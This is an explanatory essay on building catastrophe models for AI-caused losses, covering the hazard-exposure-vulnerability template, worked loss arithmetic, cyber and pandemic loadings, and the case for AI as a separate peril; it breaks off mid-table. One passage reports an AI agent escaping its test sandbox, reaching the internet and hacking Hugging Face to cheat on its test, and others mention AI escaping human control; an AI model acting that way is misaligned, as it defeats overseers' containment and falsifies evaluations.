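# Designing an AI catastrophe model on the hazard, vulnerability and exposure template

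## What a catastrophe model is, and what an AI version would have to describe

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that estimates how often losses of each size will occur. It simulates a long list of possible events, most of which have never happened, using a record of what they could harm. Insurers use the results to set premiums, to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, and to check that one bad year would not bankrupt them. The first commercial models appeared in the late 1980s and covered natural disasters.

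Since about 2024, brokers, modelling firms, insurers and AI safety researchers have been asking what a model of catastrophes caused by AI would look like. As of December 2026, nobody has published a complete one, but there are proposals, some parts of a model, and a template from wind and earthquake modelling. This section describes the template first because most of the disagreement is about which of its parts anyone can fill in for AI.

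### Why past claims were not enough

For most insurance, old claims are a good guide to new ones. *What is a catastrophe model?*, by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, explains that a motor insurer has so many accidents on file that even slow changes, such as safer cars or more expensive repairs, show up in the data. But a stretch of coast can go decades without a severe hurricane, so its claims record covers only a handful of these storms and misses most of what could happen. Old claims also become outdated. *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe*, a brochure from Verisk, which sells these models, lists changes in the number and value of properties, materials, building practices and repair costs. Before catastrophe models, some insurers took the largest loss on record and doubled it, according to The Actuary's *Insights*.

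Hurricane Andrew cost $15.5 billion in 1992 and bankrupted nine insurers, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018); Verisk and Milliman both say 11. Within hours of the storm striking Florida, one modelling firm had estimated the cost at $13 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost nearly three times as much in 2005, after adjusting for inflation, but Milliman reports that no insurer failed. It credits the catastrophe models that insurers had adopted after Andrew.

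That is probably too generous, because after Andrew insurers also raised rates and deductibles, cancelled policies and in some cases stopped selling in Florida. This comes from a modelling primer that American state regulators adopted through their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, and attached to its *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 13, 2025, Minutes* (2025).

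Where the method works, it does so because scientists know things about storms and houses that aren't in insurance claims records. Meteorologists know how hurricanes form and move. Structural engineers know from laboratory tests and from inspecting storm damage what a given wind does to a given roof. A modeller can combine this knowledge to estimate the damage a hypothetical storm would do to a town that no storm has hit before.

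### One storm and one house

This section uses the example of an invented wooden house near the Florida coast that would cost $400,000 to rebuild. Its insurance policy and the storms described below are also invented.

The model begins with an event catalogue, a list of simulated storms, each with a strength, a path and a yearly rate. A commercial catalogue holds tens of thousands of them. One storm on the list, Bruno, has a rate of 0.01, which means it occurs once a century on average. The catalogue doesn't forecast when storms will occur, so a storm like Bruno could strike twice in ten years or not at all for three hundred.

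Each event has a footprint, meaning the set of places it reaches. For every point in the footprint, the model calculates an intensity measure, such as peak wind speed for a hurricane, water depth for a flood, or ground acceleration for an earthquake. Bruno's peak wind speed at the house is 110 mph. The rest of the calculation needs only that number from the storm, which is a drastic but very useful simplification.

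The exposure database comes next, and it records the property that a hazard could damage. For the house, it holds the location, rebuilding cost, construction, age, and details such as how the builder fixed the roof to the walls and whether the windows have shutters. If the insurer knows only the postcode, the model has to rely on assumptions and the uncertainty grows, especially for floods and wildfires, where the danger can vary along a single street. Exposure used to be an input to the other parts of the model. Rohatgi (2026), in *Catastrophe Modeling Insights*, describes how it became a separate module once insurers moved from regional estimates to individual buildings.

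The vulnerability function is a curve that gives the expected damage to a building, as a share of its value, at each wind speed. The curve is often S-shaped, because damage is limited to a few lost tiles at low speeds, climbs steeply once roofs start to fail, and levels off when there is little left to destroy. If the curve for one type of house gives 25% at 110 mph, the expected damage to a $400,000 house of that type is $100,000. Two houses of the same type can suffer very different damage in the same wind, because of flying debris or poor workmanship, so the model includes a range of outcomes around the average.

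Last, the financial module works out who pays. With a deductible of $8,000 and a limit of $400,000, the owner bears $8,000 of Bruno's damage and the insurer $92,000. The insurer then adds up its losses on every house it covers inside the same footprint. Insurers fear accumulation, the build-up of policies exposed to one event, because it means a single hurricane can produce many claims at once, unlike unrelated kitchen fires.

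### Average annual loss and the exceedance curve

Now put two more storms in the catalogue. Alma is weak and fairly common, Clara rare and terrible.

| Storm | Yearly rate | Wind at the house | Mean damage | Rate × damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alma | 0.05 | 80 mph | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Bruno | 0.01 | 110 mph | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Clara | 0.002 | 150 mph | $300,000 | $600 |

The average annual loss is the sum, over all events, of the yearly rate times the mean loss. Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, give the formula, which with *r* for the rate and *L* for the loss from event *i* is:

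AAL = Σᵢ *rᵢ* × mean(*Lᵢ*)

For the house, that is $1,000 + $1,000 + $600 = $2,600 a year. If even Alma always does more than $8,000 of damage, the deductible reduces the insurer's share to $2,104. The insurer has to collect at least that much a year, before staff costs and profit.

The average annual loss is a poor guide to the risk of ruin, though. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) describes five classes of hurricane with an average annual loss of 278,000. The worst class causes a loss of 15 million and contributes 45,000 to that average. Another class causes a loss of 3 million but occurs ten times as often, so it contributes 90,000. Anyone looking only at the average would worry more about the smaller storm, even though the larger one would put them out of business.

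So modellers also draw an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly chance of a loss above each size. The calculation starts from rates. The yearly rate of losses above a size *x* is the sum, over all events, of the event's rate times the chance that its loss exceeds *x*:

Rate(*x*) = Σᵢ *rᵢ* × P(*Lᵢ* > *x*)

The rate of losses above a given amount also depends on how widely damage varies around the average. Bruno does $100,000 of damage on average, but suppose it has a 30% chance of doing more than $150,000. Alma never exceeds that figure and Clara always does. The rate of losses above $150,000 is then 0.05 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.002 × 1 = 0.005 a year.

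| Loss above | Chance with Alma | Chance with Bruno | Chance with Clara | Yearly rate | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 0.0125 | about 80 years |
| $150,000 | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0.005 | about 200 years |
| $300,000 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.001 | about 1,000 years |

The return period of a loss is one divided by the yearly chance of a loss at least that large. A rate can be higher than one, so it is not quite the same as a chance. If storms arrive independently of each other, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−rate). For small rates the two are almost the same. A rate of 0.005 a year gives a chance of 0.499%, while a rate of two a year gives a chance of 86%.

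When a model has tens of thousands of events, modellers usually simulate whole years and count how often losses of each size occur. Catalogues typically contain between 10,000 and 100,000 simulated years, according to Verisk. If modellers sort 10,000 years by each year's largest loss, the 40th from the top is the loss with a 0.4% chance of being reached or exceeded in a given year, which is a return period of 250 years. Sorting by each year's total loss gives a different curve. In Homer and Li's example, a year with losses of 500 and 300 has a largest loss of 500 and a total of 800. The choice between the two curves matters a good deal for a peril whose events come in clusters.

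### Perils with less physics

Modelling firms have since applied the template beyond natural disasters. Verisk now models terrorism, pandemics, cyber attacks and mass liability, where one product or practice leads to claims against many companies. Physics is less useful for modelling these risks, partly because attackers, unlike hurricanes, look for weak points in their targets.

Catastrophe models can disagree even when their physics is good. Milliman mapped the output of four flood models for houses in one North Carolina county. The models broadly agreed on where the risk was, but two estimated a much higher risk than the others on a barrier island. Hurricane models have had decades of testing to bring their results closer together. Flood models have had less, and a model of AI catastrophe would start with less still.

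### What counts as an AI catastrophe

"AI catastrophe" here means an event, or a single shared flaw, in which AI plays a necessary part and which harms many people or organisations together, at a cost of billions of dollars or a comparable toll in lives. Which events qualify depends mostly on whether the harm is shared in this way. For example, scammers filled a video call with deepfaked colleagues and got an employee of the engineering firm Arup to send them about $25.6 million. The loss was large, but it was confined to one company.

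Other writers use "catastrophe" for far greater harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples. An expert survey from the Institute for Security and Technology set the threshold at 10 million deaths. An insurer can therefore use the word for a long outage, while a safety researcher uses it for something on the scale of a world war.

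Four kinds of event fit the definition. The failure of a widely used model is the closest to what insurers already know. Many firms build their products on a few foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, and three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that one flaw could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, as Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Failure also includes a model's withdrawal, as in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market after three days. It returned on July 1. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a paper by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the cyber modelling firm CyberCube, describes this case and gives a real incident for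 each of the other three kinds.

People can use AI to carry out attacks. In early 2026, a criminal with little skill used AI tools to break into more than 600 FortiGate network security devices in at least 55 countries. The attacker needed only weak passwords and a tool that could search for them on a huge scale, not a software flaw.

Autonomous systems can also do harm that nobody told them to do. In July 2026, during a test of a new OpenAI model, an AI agent escaped its sealed environment through previously unknown software bugs and found a machine with internet access. It then hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, looking for information that would help it cheat on the test.

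Correlated error has no moment of impact. One lawsuit alleges that an algorithm at the insurer UnitedHealth led to elderly patients being wrongly denied care. Another alleges that AI discriminated by age against people who applied for jobs through software from the firm Workday. If the allegations are right, the same mistake repeats across many decisions, each of which looks unremarkable by itself.

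None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they are small examples of events that could be much larger. The kinds of event can overlap. Also in July 2026, an AI agent carried out a ransomware operation from the break-in to the ransom demand, but somebody presumably started it, which would make it an attack by people.

Possible losses range from billions of dollars to trillions. Near the low end, Guy Carpenter and CyberCube put the loss from a long outage at a major cloud provider at $14.3 billion, in a study covered by Insurance Journal (2019). That figure is old and concerns cloud computing, but a long outage at an AI provider would be similar. Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe that does about $100 billion of direct damage but wipes out several trillion dollars of economic output if it sets off a slowdown and frightened insurers withdraw their cover.

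The most severe outcome is the death of a large part of humanity, either through weapons that AI helps people build or through AI that escapes human control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI researchers publicly put the chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade above zero. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), a survey of 272 experts put the chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities, or causing mass harm that could kill millions, at one in five over five years. That figure combines having a capability with using it, and only the use causes a loss. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe with 10 million deaths. These are opinions, with no loss record to check them against, but they show that a serious body of experts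 assigns real probability to outcomes that hurricane models don't cover.

The table below shows roughly what an AI version would have to supply for each part of the template. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Part of the model | For the house | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Event catalogue | Simulated storms with yearly rates | Outages, attacks, agent incidents and shared errors with yearly rates |
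| Footprint | Places the storm reaches | Everyone who relies on the failed system, or whom the attack or error reaches |
| Intensity measure | Wind speed | Some number for how hard the event strikes each of them, such as hours without service |
| Exposure database | Location, value, construction | Who uses which AI system, for what, and with what safeguards |
| Vulnerability function | Share of value lost at each wind speed | Money or lives lost at each level of intensity |
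| Financial module | Deductible, limit, reinsurance | The same terms, across many types of policy that may not mention AI |

People have taken four positions on how to fill that column. Brokers at Marsh Re, until recently called Guy Carpenter, would add AI to existing models because they see it speeding up familiar attacks (Cordonnier and Davis, *Cyber risk in the age of AI*, 2026) and find the cyber framework flexible enough to include it (Guy Carpenter, *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification*, 2026). Laux and colleagues treat AI as a separate peril, with six families of event that extend well beyond cyber insurance. Safety researchers would build the hazard side from causal chains that lead step by step from an AI capability to a harm. They include Murray, Barrett and colleagues (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025) and the workshop that produced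 *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Trout and colleagues, a group of insurers, brokers and AI researchers, expect actuarial models to lag behind the technology, so they would have the industry write formal catastrophe scenarios and track who is exposed to them.

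## The case for adding AI to existing cyber and pandemic models

The easiest way to put AI into a catastrophe model is to keep the existing list of perils and adjust the rates, footprints or severities of events the model already contains. Such an adjustment is called a loading. The main advocate of this approach is the broker Guy Carpenter, now Marsh Re, and its case is stronger than the word "adjustment" implies.

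There is a good case for modelling AI losses as cyber losses when they arrive as cyber claims. A criminal who uses AI still wants a ransom or data to sell, and still gets in through a stolen password or a software flaw. The victims run the same software as before, so cyber modellers' maps of who depends on which technology remain useful. Modelling AI as a separate peril could also count one loss twice, once as ransomware and again as AI, and after many attacks nobody will know how much AI contributed. The insurer Allianz reports that AI losses often turn up as claims on cyber, directors' or product liability policies, and that most insurers cannot yet track them (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*).

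In March 2026 Guy Carpenter argued that AI would make attackers more capable within the scenarios that cyber models already cover, from everyday claims to catastrophes, and that better defences would offset at least part of this effect. It did not say what the net effect would be. It also argued that an interruption to AI services would not necessarily lead to a major accumulation of cyber claims, because companies were still using AI mostly to gain a competitive advantage, analyse information and save effort. A company can keep operating, though more slowly, if it loses such a tool for a day.

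### Frequency, footprint and severity

The method comes from *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities*, which the broker Guy Carpenter wrote with CyberCube in November 2024. CyberCube describes every event by its frequency (how often it occurs), footprint (which companies it reaches) and severity (what each of those companies loses). Severity therefore covers what a hurricane model divides between wind speed and a damage curve.

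To decide which component AI would change, the two firms went through a cyber attack stage by stage. They used the "kill chain", a list of seven steps that the defence company Lockheed Martin made popular. CyberCube added an eighth step for what happens after the attack, such as collecting the ransom.

| Part of the attack | What the two firms expected AI to do | Component it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
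| Before the break-in: choosing victims, preparing malware, delivering it | Write convincing phishing messages in bulk, find weaknesses faster | Frequency and footprint |
| After the break-in: installing malware, gaining control | Spread to more machines, avoid detection | Footprint |
| Reaching the goal: stealing or encrypting data, demanding money | Pick out valuable data, stay hidden for longer | Severity |

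Some of the expected rise in event frequency comes from small events becoming larger. A campaign that used to be too minor to model may now spread far enough to enter the catalogue. Multiplying the frequencies of existing events would miss it, so even this approach needs some new events.

Guy Carpenter and CyberCube expected defenders to have better technology than attackers and to know their own networks, while attackers see only what faces the internet. But they doubted that smaller companies would use this advantage, and predicted a wider gap between well-defended firms and the rest. That gap would make it difficult to use a single loading for the whole market. For example, the frequency loading might need to be below one for an insurer of large banks and well above one for an insurer of dental practices.

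### Ryuk and Equifax, replayed with AI

The two firms then considered how AI would have changed two real attacks. Criminals used the ransomware Ryuk against large organisations in 2018 and 2019, and it accounted for three of the ten largest ransom demands of the period, the highest of them $12.5 million. In the AI version, the malware keeps rewriting its own code, so security software that looks for familiar patterns misses it and the infection lasts longer, which increases severity. Its makers can also produce new variants without months of work, which increases frequency. The two firms acknowledge that malware may be easier to spot if it has to contact an outside AI model for new code.

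The 2017 Equifax breach exposed data on almost half of all Americans. The attackers found unprotected login details for 48 databases and ran 9,000 queries, of which only 265 returned personal information. With AI, they could have searched more precisely and disguised the outgoing traffic. Disguising it could have prolonged the breach, which ended when Equifax renewed an expired security certificate that let its staff see the traffic again.

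Better searching is the less persuasive part of this argument. The attackers wasted 97% of their queries and still got data on nearly half the country, so AI had little to add. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube also raise the more worrying possibility that AI could have found and used similar flaws at other credit bureaus. That would have turned one company's disaster into an event with a footprint across several companies. These scenarios help a modeller decide which parameter to change, but not by how much.

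### What has happened since 2024

The 2024 claims about AI's capabilities were based largely on demonstrations, such as BlackMamba, a security laboratory's program that used a language model to rewrite its own spying code. Two years later, criminals were using AI in real attacks, including the FortiGate break-ins and the ransomware operation run by an AI agent. Laux and colleagues describe the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks as shrinking from months to hours.

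The 2024 forecast that defenders would get the best tools first has partly come true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its strongest model for cyber work at that point, says that only vetted people and organisations get direct access to the version with looser safeguards. Sclafane's *Mythos Myths* (2026) reports that Jim Williamson, an insurance chief executive, also thinks defenders have the advantage. But the 2024 forecast also included slowdowns in AI progress that would bring periods of relative calm. There has been little sign of these, since Anthropic released a record-setting cyber model in June 2026, three months before Mythos 5.1.

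The bigger change is that concern has shifted from frequency and severity to accumulation. In 2025, Guy Carpenter's team told a meeting of actuaries that CyberCube and its rival Cyence both expected AI to affect frequency and severity first, according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. By September 2026, CyberCube's Richard Ford was writing about accumulation in *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one*. Cordonnier and Davis of Marsh Re take a similar view. When attackers can use a flaw within hours, fewer companies have time to fix it, and claims from many policyholders arrive together, though the lawsuits and coverage disputes will still take years.

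### Working a loading

A hypothetical example shows why it matters which component changes. An insurer has a cyber catalogue of three events, each of which costs it an average of $500,000 per company hit.

| Event | Yearly rate | Companies hit | Loss from the event | Rate × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing campaign | 0.1 | 200 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Cloud outage | 0.02 | 1,000 | $500 million | $10 million |
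| Self-spreading malware | 0.004 | 8,000 | $4 billion | $16 million |

The average annual loss is $36 million. Now suppose that AI multiplies every rate by 1.5, every footprint by 1.2 and every loss per company by 1.1. For each event, the contribution to the average is the rate times the number of companies times the loss per company, so the three factors multiply together:

1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.98

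Three changes that each look modest together almost double the average annual loss, to about $71 million. An insurer could reach the same figure by applying the whole factor of 1.98 to frequency alone or to footprint alone, but the exceedance curve would look quite different. Each cell in the table below gives the size of a loss and the average number of years between losses at least that large.

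| Loading | Smallest event | Middle event | Largest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million, 8 years | $500 million, 42 years | $4 billion, 250 years |
| Frequency × 1.98 | $100 million, 4 years | $500 million, 21 years | $4 billion, 126 years |
| Footprint × 1.98 | $198 million, 8 years | $990 million, 42 years | $7.9 billion, 250 years |
| 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1 together | $132 million, 5 years | $660 million, 28 years | $5.3 billion, 167 years |

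A frequency loading moves the curve up because the same losses happen more often. Footprint and severity loadings move it to the right because the losses are larger. An insurer with $5 billion to pay claims would survive the largest event under the frequency loading but fail under either of the other two.

In a real portfolio, footprint and severity both have ceilings. If the insurer covers only 10,000 companies, malware that already hits 8,000 of them cannot hit twice as many. If most victims already claim up to their policy limits, a severity loading adds almost nothing to the insurer's losses, although the victims are worse off. Applying one multiplier to every event can therefore overstate the tail in some cases. It can also miss companies that the old footprint left out.

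Frequency also needs care, because only successful attacks count. Matthew Berninger, a cyber analyst at Guy Carpenter's parent group, told the same meeting of actuaries that an attacker who goes from 10 attacks a week to 100 could start to look like an aggregation. With ten times as many attempts, successes would double if better defences cut the success rate by 80%, but halve if they cut it by 95%. Guy Carpenter reasonably declines to say which way the net effect goes, so its method could produce a loading above or below one.

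A rise in separate attacks would also show up mainly in the lower part of the curve. The modelling firm Moody's studied series of targeted attacks on companies that have something in common. In large, diverse portfolios, it places these series around the boundary between individual claims and catastrophes, but they can hurt a specialised insurer more than the events in a typical catastrophe model.

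### What the loading would multiply

Existing cyber loss estimates already differ by more than most plausible AI loadings. CyberCube and Guy Carpenter (2019) put the 1-in-100 annual loss from cyber catastrophes for US insurers at $14.6 billion. In 2023, Guy Carpenter ran data from 1.8 million policies through models from CyberCube, Cyence and Moody's RMS. Advisen's *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B* (2023) reports that the resulting losses for the world's cyber insurers ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion for a 1-in-200 event and from $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion for a 1-in-50 event. The highest 1-in-50 figure is more than four times the lowest. Carrier Management (2023) attributes the spread to differences in how the firms defined the footprints and interpreted the scenarios and historical data.

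So a company that switched from one model to another could change its 1-in-50 loss by more than if it added the whole AI loading of 1.98. The loading is still useful because the company can compare the same model with and without it, but giving it to two decimal places overstates its precision.

The growth of these estimates doesn't reveal an AI effect either. Guy Carpenter's later figure for the global 1-in-200 loss was $46 billion, 38% above the previous year's, according to Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn*. But industry losses grow when insurers sell more cover, even if each customer is no more likely to suffer an attack. Dividing losses by premiums removes some of that growth. Guy Carpenter (2025) estimated that American cyber insurers' losses in a 1-in-100 year would be 174% of premiums, with 69 points from ordinary claims and 105 from a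 single catastrophe. Since one event causes most of the losses in such a year, its footprint deserves at least as much attention as the number of everyday attacks.

Claims data cannot justify a loading of 1.5 while AI losses are recorded under other labels, and opinions on the risk vary widely. Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, reports that JPMorgan chief Jamie Dimon says AI has increased cyber risk tenfold, but also that cyber insurance prices keep falling. The prices are poor evidence that Dimon is wrong. Cyber reinsurance became 32% cheaper at the January 2026 renewals, and Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* attributes the fall largely to surplus capital.

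According to Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, Gallagher Re argues that reinsurers are loading their prices for uncertainty and not for actual risk, because the standard tests of AI models were never meant for underwriting. Charging for uncertainty is sensible, but it becomes a problem when a modeller enters that charge as a measured effect of AI.

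### The same method for pandemics

Guy Carpenter's papers on AI are about cyber risk, but the method also applies to pandemic models. Pandemic models simulate outbreaks of diseases that differ in how easily they spread and how often they kill, then estimate the resulting claims on life and health policies. AI could change how often people release a dangerous pathogen, by accident or on purpose, and the properties of the pathogen they release.

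Suppose a model puts the rate of severe pandemics at 0.02 a year, with 0.019 from nature and 0.001 from releases. If AI triples the release rate, the total rises by only 10%, to 0.022. But if the worst of these outbreaks have a rate of 0.001 a year and half of them come from releases, the same tripling doubles their rate. These figures are invented, but they show how an insurer that looks only at the average could miss a large increase in the worst outbreaks.

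Changes to the pathogen are harder to reduce to a multiplier. The reproduction number, *R*, is how many people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest textbook model, where people mix evenly and nobody takes precautions, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*, satisfies:

*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

The table shows what happens when *R* rises by a fifth.

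| Original *R* | Share infected | *R* after the increase | Share infected | Increase in infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 1.32 | 44% | × 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 1.8 | 73% | × 1.26 |
| 3 | 94% | 3.6 | 97% | × 1.03 |

The same loading of 1.2 more than doubles the infections in one outbreak and barely affects another. Outbreaks die out when *R* is below one, so a pathogen whose *R* rises from 0.9 to 1.08 would add an event that the old catalogue did not contain. A modeller would have to change the pathogen and run the simulation again, because multiplying the old losses would give the wrong answer. AI could also speed up vaccine development, which would reduce losses.

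### A trial with 153 novices

The best experimental evidence on the release rate comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

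The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

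Putting 1.42 into a pandemic model would be a mistake. Its range runs from a harmful effect to a large helpful one, partly because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI models are also out of date, since participants mostly used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Novices who had four hours of training with AI are also a poor guide to what a determined group with better tools could do in late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

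Even a perfect repeat of the trial with current models would measure only whether people succeed in the laboratory. The rate of deliberate releases also depends on how many people try, what they can obtain and whether anyone stops them. Participants in the trial received the materials and a laboratory, and none of them wanted to hurt anyone.

### What biological thresholds can tell a modeller

Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, are more recent and use two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

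These thresholds match the two places where AI could enter a pandemic model. CB-1 belongs with the rate because it concerns how many people could release a known pathogen, and CB-2 belongs with pathogen properties because it concerns pathogens that don't yet exist.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the second judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It made the same two judgements about Mythos 5.1 in September. Biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists using AI from those of specialists using AI. Both results are consistent with AI partly closing the gap between ordinary and rare expertise.

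The verdict was the same for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that verdict but doubts that these methods would catch a sudden jump in advance. Mowshowitz also quotes the graders' estimate that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment found that the CB-2 decision depended mostly on exercises with human participants, in which the model's judgement and ideas fell short.

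None of this can be converted into a release rate. A result of "above CB-1" could go with a rate that is 10% higher or ten times higher, depending on how many people want to cause harm and how well the safeguards work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also updates the threshold for novel weapons, so the standard of measurement has changed. Most people don't get the capability that Anthropic tests, because the company launched the public version, Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, partly out of concern that state weapons programmes could benefit. A modeller can reasonably conclude that the loading on releases should be above one, but has little basis for a more specific figure.

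### Losses with no attacker

A multiplier can't add events that are missing from the catalogue, and some AI losses don't begin with an attack of any kind. Guy Carpenter's *Artificial Intelligence* (August 2024) itself gives examples. The property company Zillow wrote off $304 million after its algorithm made bad home-buying decisions, and Air Canada paid damages because its chatbot had misinformed a passenger. Neither case involved an intruder, and the software may have been running as its makers intended.

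*CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes CyberCube's newer framework, which maps six families of AI event against eleven types of policy, most of them outside cyber insurance. A cyber model has no data on what a hiring tool or a medical algorithm decides, so it lacks the inputs to calculate losses from those decisions.

Guy Carpenter's case for extending cyber models is reasonable for outages. Cyber policies already cover some accidental failures, such as the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, and a modeller can add an AI provider to the catalogue much as earlier modellers added cloud companies. The broker also wants the industry to start modelling silent AI, the AI losses that policies neither explicitly include nor exclude. But that means adding new events to liability, property and professional insurance models, which goes well beyond adjusting a "flexible"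 cyber model and requires exposure data that a cyber model doesn't hold.

The argument that AI interruptions need not accumulate is also likely to weaken over time. It rested on two facts that Guy Carpenter's Rich McCauley set out at the 2025 meeting: too few companies depended on the same AI service, and too little of their revenue depended on it. Both can change without any advance in AI, as companies move it into their core operations. Guy Carpenter's 2024 paper had already called an AI vendor a single point of failure for its customers.

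### When both perils rise together

Separate loadings also treat the cyber and pandemic models as independent, even though the same AI system can make both perils worse. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's strongest cyber model at its release, and Anthropic also treated it as having reached CB-1. Its successor comes in two versions built on one underlying model, and the public version has safeguards for both subjects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If someone stole the underlying model, both sets of safeguards could be lost at once.

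In an invented example of the effect on the tail, AI has an 80% chance of progressing slowly and a 20% chance of progressing fast. Within each case, cyber catastrophes and pandemics occur independently.

| Yearly chance | Slow progress | Fast progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber catastrophe | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Severe pandemic | 0.5% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Both in the same year | 0.005% | 0.5% | 0.104% |

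Two teams with separate models could each estimate the average annual probability of their peril correctly, at 2.8% and 1.4%. An insurer that treated the perils as independent would multiply these and get a 0.039% chance of both in one year. The true chance is more than two and a half times as high. The average annual loss would still be correct, so the insurer could not detect the mistake from its premium calculation.

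Real correlations could be weaker. Attackers can use a new hacking tool within hours, but turning biological advice into a virus takes a lot of slow physical work, as the novices' trial shows. The two disasters might therefore share a cause and still happen years apart. Company filings offer weak evidence that correlations are stronger. Researchers at Swiss Re and the London School of Economics found that large American companies described 24% more links between their risks in 2026 than in 2019, with AI among the most connected risks, according to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*. Those links reflect what companies write about risk, which may not match how losses occur.

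The modeller can fix this by first drawing a state of AI progress for each simulated year, then using it to set the loadings in both models. This keeps the existing event lists and recovers the joint tail. But the insurer then needs a small model of AI progress to feed the other two, and has to justify the 20% figure.

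## The case for treating AI as a peril of its own

A loading can only adjust what a model already contains, and some AI losses have no counterpart in existing models. The alternative is to give AI its own event list. The fullest sketch of such a list by a catastrophe modeller is in *Machine State of Mind*, which Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum published in September 2026. Their employer, CyberCube, had helped write the case for loadings two years earlier. According to Insurance Times (2026), CyberCube observed in April 2026 that insurers were treating AI threats as a multiplier of risk rather than as a separate class.

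### Where AI stops fitting the cyber template

CyberCube builds each large event in its cyber catalogue from four parts: a threat actor, the actor's techniques, a single point of failure and the impacts. In a hypothetical example, a criminal gang (the actor) uses a stolen password (the technique) to insert ransomware into the updates of a payroll program (the single point of failure), so 2,000 employers cannot pay their staff (the impact).

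AI fits easily as a technique. Laux and colleagues agree with Guy Carpenter on this point. They describe faster phishing and cheaper attacks as an expansion of business as usual, which cyber and crime policies mostly still cover. AI also fits fairly well as a single point of failure. A model provider can suffer an outage, release a flawed version or train on poisoned data. AI coding tools may also lead many companies to use the same code libraries, so one flaw would reach more of them.

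Existing insurance categories fit poorly when AI is the actor. An AI agent can do an employee's work, and it can harm customers without any attacker, even while working as designed. Cyber policies often distinguish malicious acts from accidents, but if an agent breaks into a system, the victim suffers the same breach whether somebody ordered it or the agent was poorly trained. The harms also fall under different types of insurance. Bad professional advice leads to a malpractice claim, and a biased hiring tool leads to an employment claim. A company whose AI harms only the company itself may find that none of its policies covers the loss.

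The stronger reason to look beyond cyber models is that much of the damage from an AI catastrophe falls on policies those models don't contain. The lack of an attacker is a weaker reason, because cyber models can include accidents like the CrowdStrike failure.

### Four dimensions and six families

Laux and colleagues sort AI losses along four dimensions. "Information" covers AI whose design breaks the law or allows harm. "Intelligence" covers bad outputs and decisions, "tactics" covers AI as a tool for harm, and "technology stack" covers AI as a single point of failure. They place six families of event within these dimensions.

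| Family | Dimension | What goes wrong | A real incident |
|---|---|---|---|
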